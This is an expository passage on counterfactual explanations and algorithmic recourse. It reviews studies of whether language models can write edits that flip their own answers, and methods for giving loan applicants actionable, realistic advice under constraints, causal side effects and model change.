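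When the researchers requested the smallest edit that would work, average validity on the income task fell from 97.14 to 36.30 percent because most edits now stopped short of the boundary. Over all three tasks, exact matches rose from 2.89 to 14.9 percent, and no model exceeded 32 percent on any task. The small excess distances look better than they are, because they cover only the valid edits, and a small edit is more likely to be valid if the case was already near the boundary.

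If an edit is too large, the loan applicant could end up trying to earn far more than she needs. An edit that is too small is worse, because she could meet the target and still be turned down. The study measured distance, not how many attributes changed, so it doesn't show whether models would do better at single-attribute edits.

### Why the models missed the boundary

The wording of the request made little difference, as Llama 3.3 70B did about equally badly on house prices across 20 versions of each prompt. The choice of distance didn't explain the failures either. With L1, L2 and embedding-based distances, all of Llama's unrestricted edits were valid, but only about 12 percent of its minimal edits were. The boundary was also stable enough to find, since 91.4 percent of Llama's invalid edits stayed invalid under all 50 wordings of the income question.

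Trouble with arithmetic may explain some of the failures. In a separate test, the models had to pick the nearest of four houses by Gower's distance, where guessing is right 25 percent of the time. Models without extended reasoning were right 58 to 72 percent of the time. The DeepSeek models scored above 98 percent and o3 scored 100 percent, but they couldn't reliably find small valid edits either.

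Another possible cause is that models are poor at predicting their own answers. In the 30 transcripts of DeepSeek-R1 70B's reasoning on the house task that the researchers read, the model considered what houses generally cost and never tried to predict its own answer. When the researchers told it to predict its answer for at least five candidate edits, validity rose only from 21.44 to 23.34 percent, and the predictions were often wrong. The researchers suggest that models lack this ability because standard training never rewards them for predicting what they would say in another conversation.

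### Larger models and more convincing edits

In September 2026, Kalyvas and colleagues reported that larger models were much better at editing text to change their own answers. They tested ten 2024 models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The share of valid edits rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. On movie reviews, the smallest Llama model succeeded 4 percent of the time and the largest 89 percent, averaged over three prompts. The rate can't exceed 100 percent, and it already flattens among the largest models. With the basic prompt, Qwen's 32-billion and 72-billion models changed their answers on 92 and 94 percent of reviews.

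One of the three prompts made the model list the words behind its original answer, then change only some of them. It produced the second version of the movie review above. This prompt led to the edits closest to the original text in 15 of the 20 combinations of model and task. It also scored highest in 15 combinations on human agreement, the share of an edit's changes that fell on passages human annotators had marked as evidence.

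These smaller, more human-like edits didn't always work better. For the largest Qwen model on reviews, closeness rose from 0.78 to 0.89 compared with the basic prompt, but validity fell from 94 to 83 percent. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that the prompt that produced these edits makes explanations less faithful, meaning less often valid, but their figures are more mixed. Validity was lower than with the basic prompt for the three largest Qwen models on both tasks, but higher in 11 of the 20 combinations. It was lower in 13 than with a third prompt, which kept the original answer in the conversation. A designer can't assume that a convincing edit is valid.

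The 2025 and 2026 results seem to conflict, partly because the studies measure minimality differently. The largest models in the later study succeeded about 90 percent of the time when they had to make minimal changes, while the average in the earlier one was 36 percent at best. The 2025 study could compare each edit with the nearest valid one, because its largest dataset had only 1,936 cases. Nobody can list every possible movie review, so Kalyvas and colleagues measure how much of the original text remains. They acknowledge that an edit with a high score isn't necessarily the smallest possible. An edit that keeps 90 percent of a long review might still change ten times as many words as necessary.

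The house task is also harder than the review task because changing a house's attributes just enough to change the model's answer requires information about where the model's own threshold lies. Replacing "dull" with "engaging" may move a review well past the boundary between negative and positive, and a model can predict that without any information about itself.

### Results for newer models

Research from 2026 covers newer models, but it tests related abilities rather than excess distance. In February, Mayne and colleagues reported on 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They measured whether a model's explanations in ordinary prose helped other models predict its answer to a slightly different case. The explanations eliminated 11 to 37 percent of the prediction errors, but about 5 to 15 percent of the explanations, depending on the model, misled all five predictors.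 In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue toward four men instead of swerving into four women, and its explanation cited a preference for not intervening. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve into the men.

Researchers disagree about whether such explanations draw on real self-knowledge. In the February study, models' own explanations were 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more useful than those written by models from other families. But in May, *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) examined tests in which a simple statistical model that saw only the input did as well as the language model itself. In August, Karvonen and colleagues reported that training helped models predict how an edit would change their behavior, but a different model with the same training predicted those changes equally well.

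*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, September 2026) compared models' predictions of their own behavior with their actual behavior and found a correlation of only 0.04. Showing a model the exact test items raised the correlation to 0.24, but asking it instead about capable AI agents in general gave 0.28. The most advanced models showed no detectable gain in knowledge specific to themselves.

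The medical test by Deb Purkayastha and colleagues, also from September, is closer to the 2025 study because the models had to write small edits. Six models made 900 attempts, and 25.3 percent were valid. The best, MedGemma 27B, answered 87.1 percent of the original questions correctly but wrote valid edits for 63.3 percent. The standard was stricter than in the other studies because an edit had to lead to one particular answer and an automated judge had to rate it as realistic. No clinicians checked the judge's decisions.

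### Generate an edit, test it, then shrink it

A designer can easily test the edits a language model proposes, so doesn't need to know whether the model understands itself. The first step is to ask the model for an edit without requiring it to be small. In the 2025 study, this nearly always produced a valid edit. Even if that edit is larger than necessary, it is a better starting point than a small one that fails.

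The designer then submits the edited input in a fresh context. If the model's answers vary, one test isn't enough. Karvonen and colleagues collected 30 responses to each version. If the edit fails, the designer can return it to the model with feedback and test the next attempt. *iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) automates this loop for language models that explain a separate, smaller classifier. Compared with three earlier methods, *iFlip* raised validity by 78.8 percent and lowered semantic similarity by 4.95 percent. The loop stops at the first valid edit, because further rewriting can make it invalid again.

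That first valid edit may be much larger than necessary, so the designer should save it and search for a smaller one. For a number, an efficient method is to keep testing the midpoint between the highest rejected value and the lowest approved one. Suppose a language model applies the bank's scoring rule, and its explanation gives the applicant a target income of $160,000. The designer tests $100,000, halfway between that and her actual income of $40,000, and the model approves. It then rejects $70,000, approves $85,000 and rejects $77,500. After four tests, the threshold must lie between $77,500 and $85,000, and a few more would bring the designer close to the true figure of $80,000. This method assumes that a higher income never turns an approval into a rejection. If it might, the designer has to test values across the whole range.

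For a text, the designer can check whether a smaller edit would work by restoring some of the original words. The three replacements in the second version of the movie review allow six smaller edits, three with one replacement and three with two. If all six fail, the edit needs all three replacements, although changing one other word might have been enough. When an edit changes many words, there are too many combinations to test, but the designer can still use backward selection. This also works for an image, one region at a time. Unless the designer has tested every smaller edit, they should call the result the smallest edit found, not the smallest possible.

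## Check whether one change is within the person's power

The smallest valid edit may be something the person can't do. Under L1, the smallest edit for the loan applicant was four more years in her job, which doesn't help if she needs the money in two years. A designer who wants to give advice has to list the changes the applicant can make before checking whether one of them is enough to change the decision.

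### Write down the limits

Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction without Preclusion*, list the kinds of limit that apply to lending data. The table adapts their list.

| Kind of limit | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed attribute | Number of dependents | The change must be 0 |
| One-way change | Highest degree | The change can't be negative |
| Bound | A debt of $10,000 | It can fall by at most $10,000 |
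| Whole numbers | Number of credit cards | Five cards can become four, but not 4.5 |
| Valid categories | Home: owns, rents or other | Exactly one of the three must be true |
| Logical link | Savings account and its balance | Without an account, the balance is 0 |
| Link through time | Length of account history and age | Two more years of history add two years to age |

The first four limits each concern a single attribute, so a program can check them easily. The last three concern how attributes relate to each other, and many methods ignore them. Suppose a model stores monthly income as three yes-or-no attributes, for whether it is at least $3,000, at least $5,000, and at least $10,000. A search that treats these attributes as separate can change the third to yes and leave the second at no, which is impossible because any income of at least $10,000 is also at least $5,000.

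Ignoring these links between attributes makes approval look more attainable than it is. Kothari and colleagues tested a logistic regression on the FICO data. When they required only that certain attributes change in one direction and that values stay whole numbers, about 99 percent of rejected applicants seemed to have a way to get approved. With all the limits in place, 22.2 percent had no way to get approved.

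Some limits depend on how much time the person has. Luzio (2026), in *Leaf Values as Coordinates*, describes advice to raise the average age of an applicant's credit accounts from 38 to 74 months, and counts it as impossible because the applicant would have had to open the accounts three years earlier. Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Responsiveness Scores*, also use the FICO data but let the average age rise. Each choice suits a different deadline. Nobody can make an account three years older by next month, but an applicant who opens no new accounts can raise the average by waiting. A designer should therefore choose a time span first and set every limit for that span.

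Other limits are a matter of judgment. In the German Credit data, Ustun and colleagues let applicants ask for a smaller loan, while Cheon and colleagues hold the amount fixed. If the amount is fixed, people may be classified as having no options when they could borrow less.

Kothari and colleagues recommend starting with undisputed limits that apply to everyone. If even these leave a person no way to get approved, the finding is hard to challenge. If they do leave a way, the person may still be unable to use it, because they may face further limits that the designer doesn't know about, and each one can only remove options. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) reports that edits also became less plausible when personal limits left people fewer attributes to act on.

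### Find the easiest permitted change

Ustun and colleagues turn the limits into a search problem. Let x be the person's current attributes, a the change to them, A(x) the set of changes open to this person, and f the model. The task is to find the a that solves

minimize cost(a; x) subject to f(x + a) = approval and a in A(x).

This works like the search for the nearest counterfactual, but it considers only permitted changes and replaces distance with a score meant to reflect how difficult each change is. If no permitted change leads to approval, the person has no recourse under these limits.

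Ustun and colleagues measure the difficulty of a change, which they call its cost, by the share of the population it would move someone past. One version takes the largest shift in any attribute. If the lowest score for a successful action is 0.25, every successful action moves at least one attribute by 25 percentile points or more. This version ignores how many attributes change, because further changes no larger than the biggest one add nothing to the score. For advice to individuals, they propose another version that adds up the shifts and gives more weight to gains near the top. Moving from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income counts as over six times as hard as moving from the 50th to the 55th.

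For a linear model, standard optimization software solved the problem in under a tenth of a second in their tests by searching a grid of allowed values for each attribute. If the software finds no action, then none exists, as long as the grid includes the end points of each attribute's range.

The designer can also run the search with and without a rule that at most one attribute may change. If only the search without the rule finds an answer, the person has recourse that a single-attribute explanation would hide.

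*Diverse and Plausible Algorithmic Recourse via Tractable Recourse Distributions* (Sabu, Suresh and Krishnan, 2026) similarly treats fixed and one-way attributes as strict limits, but keeping changes small and few only as a preference. That is the right priority for advice, since a person can often manage a second change but can't change a fixed attribute.

### The loan applicant with two years to spare

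Suppose that within two years the loan applicant could earn up to $15,000 more, repay any or all of her $10,000 debt, and stay in her job throughout. She starts at −2 and needs to reach 0.

| Change | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Income +$15,000 | −1.25 | Rejected |
| Debt −$10,000 | −1 | Rejected |
| Years +2 | −1 | Rejected |
| Income +$15,000 and debt −$10,000 | −0.25 | Rejected |
| Income +$15,000 and years +2 | −0.25 | Rejected |
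| Debt −$10,000 and years +2 | 0 | Approved |
| Income +$10,000, debt −$5,000 and years +2 | 0 | Approved |
| All three changes in full | 0.75 | Approved |

No single change is enough, even if she makes it as large as she can. A program restricted to one attribute would find no option for her, although she would reach the threshold exactly by clearing her debt and staying two more years.

That plan leaves no margin, since owing even $100 at the end would get her rejected. With the full $15,000 raise, she would have to repay only $2,500.

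For a linear model with separate limits on each attribute, you can quickly check whether any combination of changes works by setting every attribute to its most helpful limit and computing the score. Her score at those limits is 0.75, so some combination works. If she couldn't wait at all, her best possible score would be −2 + 0.75 + 1 = −0.25, so no combination of a raise and repayment would be enough.

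### When a linear model leaves everyone a way to approval

Ustun and colleagues state simple conditions under which a linear model offers recourse to everyone or may fail to.

If people can change every attribute freely and the model approves at least one profile, everyone has recourse, because anyone can move to that profile. Being able to change every attribute freely is a strong condition, since a single attribute that can change in only one direction can put the approved profile out of reach.

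If attributes have no bounds, everyone has recourse as long as one attribute that affects the score can be changed. In the loan model, anyone can get approved by earning enough. This guarantee means little in practice, since a raise from $50,000 to $1 million would count as recourse.

If all attributes have bounds and at least one is fixed, some people may have no recourse. Suppose a bank gives one point for a savings account and one for a guarantor, subtracts two points from anyone who has ever defaulted, and approves at two points. Someone with a past default can reach zero at most, so they can't be approved whatever they change. If a model uses only fixed attributes, no rejected person has recourse.

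The bounds the designer chooses therefore partly determine whether a model offers recourse. Ustun and colleagues prefer loose bounds, so that nobody is wrongly told they have no options, and rely on the cost function to expose unrealistic options.

### How modeling choices affect recourse

In their first credit experiment, Ustun and colleagues trained nine versions of a logistic regression to predict which of 30,000 credit card customers would default. Each version had a different penalty for using many attributes. The researchers assumed that people could change their spending, payments and education, but not their age, marital status or history of overdue payments.

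The penalty had little effect on accuracy but a large effect on recourse. With small penalties, every rejected person had recourse. As the penalty grew, the model dropped attributes that people could have changed, which left some of them with no recourse. The median cost for those who still had recourse rose from 0.20 to 0.39. A model that uses few attributes may be easier to explain, but it can leave people fewer ways to get a better decision.

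The main obstacle was an attribute that recorded whether a person had ever defaulted. Ustun and colleagues suggest replacing it with one that records only recent defaults, so that a person who stops defaulting can eventually change it.

The second experiment used Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 150,000 borrowers. One model was trained on 112,500 of them, and another on the same group without the 14,380 people under 35. Both approved 10 percent of applicants. The median rejected young adult would have to move at least one attribute by 14 percentile points under the first model and by 66 under the second, largely because the second model's training data included no one that age. A third experiment found that the size of the change needed could differ between men and women with similar predicted risk, even though the model didn't use sex.

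A permitted change can still be bad advice. In the second experiment, one suggestion for a 28-year-old was to increase the number of payments made 60 to 89 days late from zero to one. The model gave such payments a positive weight, and the limits allowed their number to rise. Paying a bill late is within anyone's power, so a designer has to rule out such advice explicitly.

### How many changes to one attribute would work

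Cheon and colleagues measure how useful it would be to change a particular attribute. Its responsiveness score is

permitted changes to this attribute alone that get the desired result / all permitted changes to this attribute alone.

In their example, the model rejects a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor. The number of loans could fall to two, one or zero, and the model would approve the applicant with one or zero, so the score for loans is 2/3. The only possible change to the guarantor attribute is to find one, which would also lead to approval, so its score is 1. Age is fixed, so it scores 0.

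The score depends heavily on the limits the designer sets. Suppose the loan applicant could stay in her job for one to eight more years, counted in whole years, or raise her income by up to $60,000 in steps of $10,000. Staying at least four more years would work, which is five of eight options, or 0.63. A raise of at least $40,000 would work, which is three of six, or 0.5. If the designer allowed only five more years, the score for years would fall to two of five, or 0.4, which is below the score for income, even though her situation and the model would be the same.

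A high score doesn't mean a change is easy either, because a raise of $60,000 counts as much as one of $10,000. Cheon and colleagues designed the score for notices that name attributes without saying how far to change them. In those notices, it makes sense to name the attribute where a random change would most often succeed. But if the explanation gives a target, the applicant needs to know how hard it is to reach.

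A score of 0 is more informative because it means that no permitted change to that attribute works by itself. Under the applicant's two-year limits, all three attributes score 0. Cheon and colleagues point out that this can mean either that nothing works or that only changing several attributes together does, so a designer who sees only zeros has to search for combinations.

### What credit notices leave out

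Many US lenders use SHAP or LIME, two methods that estimate how much each attribute contributed to a prediction, to choose the reasons they list in rejection notices. Cheon and colleagues tested whether changing the attributes named in these notices would help people get approved. They trained three kinds of model on three lending datasets and built notices that named the four highest-scoring attributes. They enforced only the limits on changes that apply to everyone, so their results are a best case.

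The table gives percentages of rejected applicants. The last two columns show how often a notice named only attributes that could not reverse the decision by themselves.

| Data and model | One change works | Only a joint change works | Nothing works | SHAP notice can't help | LIME notice can't help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO, logistic regression | 41.0 | 36.8 | 22.2 | 77.3 | 92.7 |
| FICO, random forest | 31.7 | 37.0 | 31.3 | 78.2 | 86.5 |
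| FICO, boosted trees | 25.3 | 21.6 | 53.1 | 82.3 | 93.2 |
| German Credit, logistic regression | 74.2 | 18.3 | 7.4 | 100.0 | 91.7 |
| German Credit, random forest | 48.0 | 23.4 | 28.6 | 89.1 | 100.0 |
| German Credit, boosted trees | 68.2 | 20.0 | 11.8 | 99.1 | 100.0 |
| Give Me Some Credit, logistic regression | 72.4 | 12.0 | 15.6 | 46.8 | 65.5 |
| Give Me Some Credit, random forest | 93.2 | 6.6 | 0.2 | 26.8 | 56.5 |
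| Give Me Some Credit, boosted trees | 76.0 | 12.5 | 11.5 | 43.3 | 41.8 |

The share of people with no single-attribute option ranged from 7 percent for the random forest on Give Me Some Credit to 75 percent for boosted trees on the FICO data. Many of them could still have been approved by changing several attributes. On the FICO data, 62 percent could have done so under logistic regression, 54 percent under the random forest and 29 percent under boosted trees. In the same order, the figures were 71, 45 and 63 percent for German Credit, and 43, 97 and 52 percent for Give Me Some Credit. A lender that searched only for single changes would have wrongly told these people that they had no options.

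Some of the unhelpful notices were unavoidable, because no list of separate attributes can help someone who needs a joint change or has no options. With logistic regression on the FICO data, 77.3 percent of SHAP notices couldn't help. Those unavoidable cases made up 59 percent of all notices, and another 18 percent went to people who had a single-attribute option that the notice didn't list. On German Credit, no SHAP notice for the logistic regression listed a useful attribute, although 74.2 percent of recipients had a single-attribute option.

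These notices may still have given the true reasons for the rejection, even where they were useless as advice. Removing fixed attributes from the notices helped only somewhat. For logistic regression, the share of SHAP notices that couldn't help fell from 77.3 to 70.3 percent on the FICO data, from 100 to 65.1 percent on German Credit, and from 46.8 to 33.1 percent on Give Me Some Credit.

The share of rejected people with no options depended heavily on the model. On the FICO data, all three models separated reliable borrowers from risky ones about equally well, but the share was 22 percent for logistic regression and 53 percent for boosted trees. Kothari and colleagues had trained boosted trees on the same data and found a share of only 22.3 percent, though their figures for the other two kinds of model matched those of Cheon and colleagues exactly. A lender can therefore lower this share,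 sometimes without losing accuracy, by comparing several trained models before choosing one.

### Say how far and in which direction

People may need to know which values of an attribute would get them approved, not just which attribute to change. Cheon and colleagues trained boosted trees on a version of the Give Me Some Credit dataset that kept exact amounts. For each of 23,459 rejected people, they sampled 500 changes to each changeable attribute. One person was using 99 percent of their available credit. The model would have approved them at 66 percent, rejected them at 55 percent, and approved them again at anything below about 50 percent. For another person, who earned $4,100 a month, the only income change that would have led to approval was a drop of at least $581.

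About 69 percent of the rejected people had at least one attribute that could reverse the decision by itself. Only 46 percent had one that kept working at every value past some threshold, and only 32 percent had one that also worked in the direction people would expect. For everyone else, advice such as "improve your income" or "use less of your credit" could fail even when it named the right attribute. An explanation meant as advice should give the target value, the direction, and any range beyond the target where the model would reject the person again.

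### Apply the limits during the search

If a method finds the best edit first and the changes the person can't make are then removed, the remaining edit may no longer be valid. Luzio tested this on three datasets by restoring the original value wherever a method had recommended an impossible change. For NICE, which copies values from a similar approved case, the average share of valid edits fell from 99.3 to 40.9 percent.

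Luzio argues that ruling out changes a person can't make hurts sparse advice most, because deleting one of two changes leaves little behind. Luzio's method, COACH, changes 58 percent of the attributes on the FICO data, compared with 14 percent for NICE. COACH takes the limits on what a person can change into account when it chooses its edits, and NICE doesn't. When Luzio instead applied the limits to both methods afterward, COACH's edits stayed valid more often on the FICO data (54.7 percent of cases, compared with 37.2 percent for NICE) but slightly less often on the other two datasets. These results are only weak evidence against sparse advice. They more clearly support building the limits into the search, which raised COACH's average validity from 44.7 to 57.2 percent.

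Kothari and colleagues found that methods that can't handle all the limits may recommend something impossible or find nothing when an option exists. For boosted trees on the FICO data, DiCE gave impossible advice to 42.1 percent of rejected people and no advice to 42.7 percent, about half of whom did have a way to get approved. The method of Ustun and colleagues, which handles limits on single attributes but not links between them, gave impossible advice to 41.1 percent of people rejected by the logistic regression.

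To avoid both errors, Kothari and colleagues list every profile a person could reach within the limits and run the model on each one. If the model approves none of them, they have proved that the person has no recourse. The method works for any model, but only if each attribute has a limited number of possible values.

When there are too many profiles to list, a designer can test a random sample. *Responsiveness Verification* (Cheon, Stewart and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for the sample size. If none of 299 randomly chosen permitted changes works, the designer can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent of them do, though some may still work. Under the loan applicant's two-year limits, about 9 percent of evenly spread combinations lead to approval, so the designer would soon find one by sampling. If she couldn't raise her income, the only combination that would work is clearing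 the whole debt and staying the full two years, and random sampling would almost certainly miss it.

When people disagree about the limits, the same paper suggests checking whether the person has any options under each proposed set. If there are none under any set, the disagreement doesn't matter, but if the result varies, someone has to settle which limits are right. Removing one limit at a time also shows which ones block the person. The loan applicant would have a single-attribute option if she could wait four years instead of two, but removing the limit on repayment wouldn't help, because she can't repay more than she owes.

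Checking applicants one by one can miss a group of people who have no way to get approved. *Understanding Fixed Predictions via Confined Regions* (Lawless, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes how to search for whole regions of profiles in which nobody can change their result. In the loan model, if every applicant had the same limits as this one, anyone who scored below −2.75 would be in such a region. A bank can look for these regions before it uses a model, when the model is still easy to change.

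### What to tell the person

The loan applicant's result depends on how long she can wait. The other limits stay the same in each row.

| Time she can wait | Best score from one change | Best score from all changes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four years | 0 | 1.75 | One change works |
| Two years | −1 | 0.75 | Only a joint change works |
| No time | −1 | −0.25 | No permitted change works |

If one change works, the bank can give a single-attribute explanation. It should state the target and what has to stay the same: "You would qualify after four more years in your current job if your income and debt did not change."

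If only a joint change works, the bank should say so and describe the whole combination: "No single change would be enough within two years. You would qualify if you repaid your full debt of $10,000 and stayed in your job for two more years. Doing only one of these would not be enough." Without the last sentence, she might repay the debt, apply again and be rejected. Cheon and colleagues also recommend warning people in this group not to treat the attributes as independent.

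If no permitted change works, a list of things to improve would mislead the applicant. The bank should tell her that nothing she could do within the stated limits would lead this model to approve her, and say what those limits are, because she may know of an option that the bank ruled out. The bank should say this only if it has proved that no such option exists. If it searched and found no option, it should say only that.

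Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding explanations from people whose result can't change and alerting the model's developers or regulators instead. The alert is a good idea, but withholding the explanation goes too far. The law may require lenders to give these applicants reasons, and someone who can't improve her own figures has even more need to check them for errors or challenge the model. The bank can give her the reasons for the decision without presenting them as steps toward a loan, and tell her how to correct her data or ask for a human review.

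## Check what else changes and whether the result will last

An applicant may be able to make an edit and still be rejected. Her other attributes may change along with the one she works on, the edit may take her years, and the bank may be using a different model when she reapplies.

### Side effects of an action

A counterfactual explanation holds constant every attribute it doesn't change, but in practice attributes affect each other. *Explanation Hacking* (Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes a medical system that suggests gaining weight but lowering one's body mass index. No adult can do both, because the index rises with weight when height stays the same.

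Predicting what an action will do requires a causal model. The usual kind has an equation for each attribute, which calculates its value from its causes plus a remainder for everything the equation leaves out. An action sets one attribute to a new value, and the equations then give the new values of the attributes that depend on it.

Karimi and colleagues use such a model to argue that the nearest counterfactual can be poor advice. In their example, a bank approves a loan once

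salary + 5 × savings − $225,000

reaches zero. The applicant earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in savings, so the total is $25,000 too low. If only one attribute changes, the applicant needs either a salary of $100,000 or savings of $30,000.

Now suppose that people save 30 percent of their salary. This accounts for $22,500 of the applicant's savings, and the remaining $2,500 stays the same. With a salary of $85,000, savings would rise to $25,500 + $2,500 = $28,000, and $85,000 + 5 × $28,000 is exactly $225,000. A raise of $10,000 is therefore enough, although a method that holds savings constant would put the required raise at $25,000.

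The resulting profile differs from the original in two attributes and is farther from it than the profile with $30,000 in savings. By the paper's measure, however, reaching it takes about half as much effort, because the applicant only has to get the raise. A designer who allows only one attribute to change would rule out this profile even though it requires only one action.

Side effects can also cancel the benefit of a change. In an example from the same paper, a farming team wants a higher yield from its rice paddy, and a counterfactual recommends a higher location. If every 100 meters of elevation lowers the temperature by 1°C, the move may leave the predicted yield unchanged.

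Karimi and colleagues prove that making only the changes listed in a counterfactual will, in general, produce exactly the profile it describes only if the changed attributes don't affect any others. If they do, the person would also have to act on the affected attributes to keep them from changing, and the usual distance measures count that effort as zero.

They also tested the argument on part of the German Credit data. One rejected customer was a 32-year-old man who had asked for $1,938 over 24 months. The nearest counterfactual changed only his age, which meant waiting six years. The causal method's plan was to wait one year and borrow $800 less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. By the method's measure, this plan took 42 percent less effort. Across 50 rejected people, acting on the nearest counterfactual took an average of 39 percent more effort than following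 the causal method when the model was a logistic regression, and 65 percent more when it was a decision tree.

These figures depend on the causal equations being right. The researchers drew the causal links themselves and estimated their strength from the data, then used the same equations to find the actions and calculate their effects. Nobody in the study followed the advice.

### Side effects in the loan model

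The applicant in the loan model needs two more points. Suppose each extra year in her job raises her income by $2,500. A year then adds 0.5 points directly and 2.5 × 0.05 = 0.125 points through her income, or 0.625 in all. She needs 2 / 0.625 = 3.2 more years, rather than the four she would need if her income stayed the same.

Changing jobs has the opposite side effect, because it resets her years in the job to zero. A new job that pays $80,000 would then leave her at −1, as explained earlier using Barocas and colleagues' argument. The table shows what she would need instead.

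| Action | Income | Debt | Years in job | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay 4 years, with no raises | $40,000 | $10,000 | 6 | 0 | Approved |
| Stay 3.2 years, with raises | $48,000 | $10,000 | 5.2 | 0 | Approved |
| Move to a job that pays $80,000 | $80,000 | $10,000 | 0 | −1 | Rejected |
| Move to a job that pays $100,000 | $100,000 | $10,000 | 0 | 0 | Approved |
| Move to a job that pays $80,000 and stay 1.6 years, with raises | $84,000 | $10,000 | 1.6 | 0 | Approved |

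The explanation "with an income of $80,000 you would have been approved" is true of the model in every row. It works as advice if her current employer doubles her pay immediately. If she has to change jobs, she needs either an income of $100,000 to be approved right away, or $80,000 and another year and a half of waiting.

People can change some attributes only indirectly. Karimi and colleagues give the example of a credit score, which nobody can raise directly but which may improve when someone saves more. A designer who treats such an attribute as fixed will underestimate what the person can achieve. The designer should rule out direct changes to the attribute but let it change in response to other actions.

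### What to do when the causal model is unknown

Lenders rarely have a causal model. They would need to know which of perhaps dozens of attributes affect which others, and by how much, and they can't learn this from ordinary lending data. For example, people who have been in a job longer may earn more because employers reward loyalty, or because people leave badly paid jobs sooner. Staying would raise the applicant's pay only in the first case.

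Karimi and colleagues accept the criticism that the true causal model is rarely known, but point out that it applies to any method that recommends actions. A method that ignores causes in effect assumes that the attributes are independent, or that people can change one and keep the others fixed without effort. Those assumptions are usually less realistic than a rough causal model.

A rough model can still do harm. If the bank tells the applicant to wait 3.2 years and the raises never come, her score will be 2 − 1 + 2.6 − 4 = −0.4, and the bank will reject her. Waiting four years would work with or without raises, as long as her pay didn't fall. When the bank is unsure about a helpful side effect, it is safer to leave that effect out of the target and tell her she might qualify sooner. The bank should always include a harmful side effect, such as losing her years in the job.

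Some methods work with partial causal knowledge. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) shows that no method can guarantee recourse without the true equations, and proposes two methods for finding actions that succeed with high probability. One averages over many equations that fit the data. The other requires knowing only which attributes affect which, and estimates the average effect of an action on people similar to the applicant.

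A third approach, *RealAC* (Arefeen, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh, 2026), doesn't need causal knowledge. It measures how strongly each pair of attributes is related in the original data and penalizes counterfactuals in which that relationship differs. This discourages advice such as taking more steps without walking any farther. However, its measure, mutual information, is the same in both directions, so it can't show whether staying in a job raises pay. The method makes the recommended profile more realistic but doesn't show which action would lead to it.

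### How long the edit takes

Under L1 distance with the scales used earlier, the closest edit is for the applicant to stay in her job four more years, which has a size of 2. The joint edit, in which she earns $10,000 more, repays $5,000 and stays two more years, has a size of 3, but she could finish it two years sooner.

This happens because L1 adds up the changes, while a person can often make several at once. She can repay debt and look for a raise during her two years in the job. The time an edit takes is closer to the time of its slowest part than to the sum of its parts. If time matters most, spreading the change over several attributes can be better than concentrating it on one.

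Side effects also help here. If her pay rises by $2,500 a year, she will earn $45,000 after two years with no other change, and her score will be −0.75. Repaying $7,500 of debt would then close the gap. She could also complete the original joint edit with only $5,000 more income than the raises bring.

A longer plan also leaves more time for conditions to change. *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) notes that improving one's debt-to-income ratio can take months, and that by then inflation, seasonal interest rates and new versions of the model can make the original advice useless or even harmful. The paper tested methods designed to withstand such changes on decision problems with a trend over time. Their advice failed more often as time passed, and the results were worse when the trend was stronger.

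A longer plan can be much less likely to work. Suppose the bank retrains its model once a year, and each new model has a 10 percent chance of making the advice fail. If these chances are independent, the advice has a 0.9² = 81 percent chance of still working after two years and a 0.9⁴ = 66 percent chance after four.

### Comparing the edit with changes people have made

Researchers usually judge whether an edit is realistic by checking whether the edited profile resembles a real person's. That doesn't show whether anyone has ever moved from a profile like the applicant's to one like the edited one. Longitudinal data, which follow the same people over time, can show whether this has happened.

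Asemota and Hooker (2024), in *Longitudinal Counterfactual Explanations*, propose measuring how far a recommended change is from changes that have occurred before. If D₁, D₂ and so on are the observed changes, the longitudinal distance is

the average of ‖(x′ − x) − Dᵢ‖ over the s most similar observed changes,

after dividing each attribute by how much its changes typically vary.

Suppose the bank has records of how three customers changed over two years, and s is 1. The scales are $10,000 for income, $5,000 for debt and two years for time in the job, and the distance is the sum of the scaled differences.

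| Customer | Change in income | Change in debt | Change in years | Distance from income edit | Distance from joint edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +$5,000 | −$2,000 | +2 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| B | +$30,000 | $0 | −3 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| C | +$8,000 | −$6,000 | +2 | 5.4 | 0.4 |

The income edit, which raises pay by $40,000 and changes nothing else, has a longitudinal distance of 2.5, compared with 0.4 for the joint edit. It looks odd partly because the raise is so large, and partly because her years in the job stay the same. That is almost impossible over two years, since she would either stay and gain two years or leave and start again from zero. Changing a single attribute can therefore be the least realistic kind of edit over time, even if it looks the simplest.

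Asemota and Hooker first tested their measure on hospital records. A model used 1,350 attributes to predict which patients would suffer acute respiratory failure, and the researchers had measurements from admission and four hours later. They used DiCE to generate ten counterfactuals for each of 229 patients for whom the model predicted respiratory failure. When DiCE could change any attribute, 74 percent of its counterfactuals changed something that had not changed for any patient in the data. About half altered an attribute such as religion or hospital ward. Fewer than a third of patients received even one counterfactual that resembled an observed change.

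When DiCE could change only vital signs, all its counterfactuals resembled observed changes, but it found counterfactuals for only 120 of the 229 patients. These changed five attributes on average, compared with 30 for the unrestricted counterfactuals, so having fewer changes may have helped. Asemota and Hooker think the choice of attributes also mattered, because vital signs change often and many other attributes hardly ever do.

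In a second test, they used the longitudinal distance while searching for edits that would raise a person's predicted income above a threshold. With a threshold of $50,000, an ordinary search produced valid edits 93 percent of the time, but 84 percent of its edits changed something like marital status or nationality. The longitudinal search never changed such attributes, but only 53 percent of its edits were valid, and 22 percent of people got no valid edit at all. With a threshold of $30,000, which more people reach, 90 percent of the longitudinal search's edits were valid.

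The income data covered only one point in time, so the researchers simulated changes by letting people change careers, gain education and grow older. As expected, the longitudinal search never changed anyone's nationality, because the simulation didn't either. The number of edits that stopped being valid is more informative.

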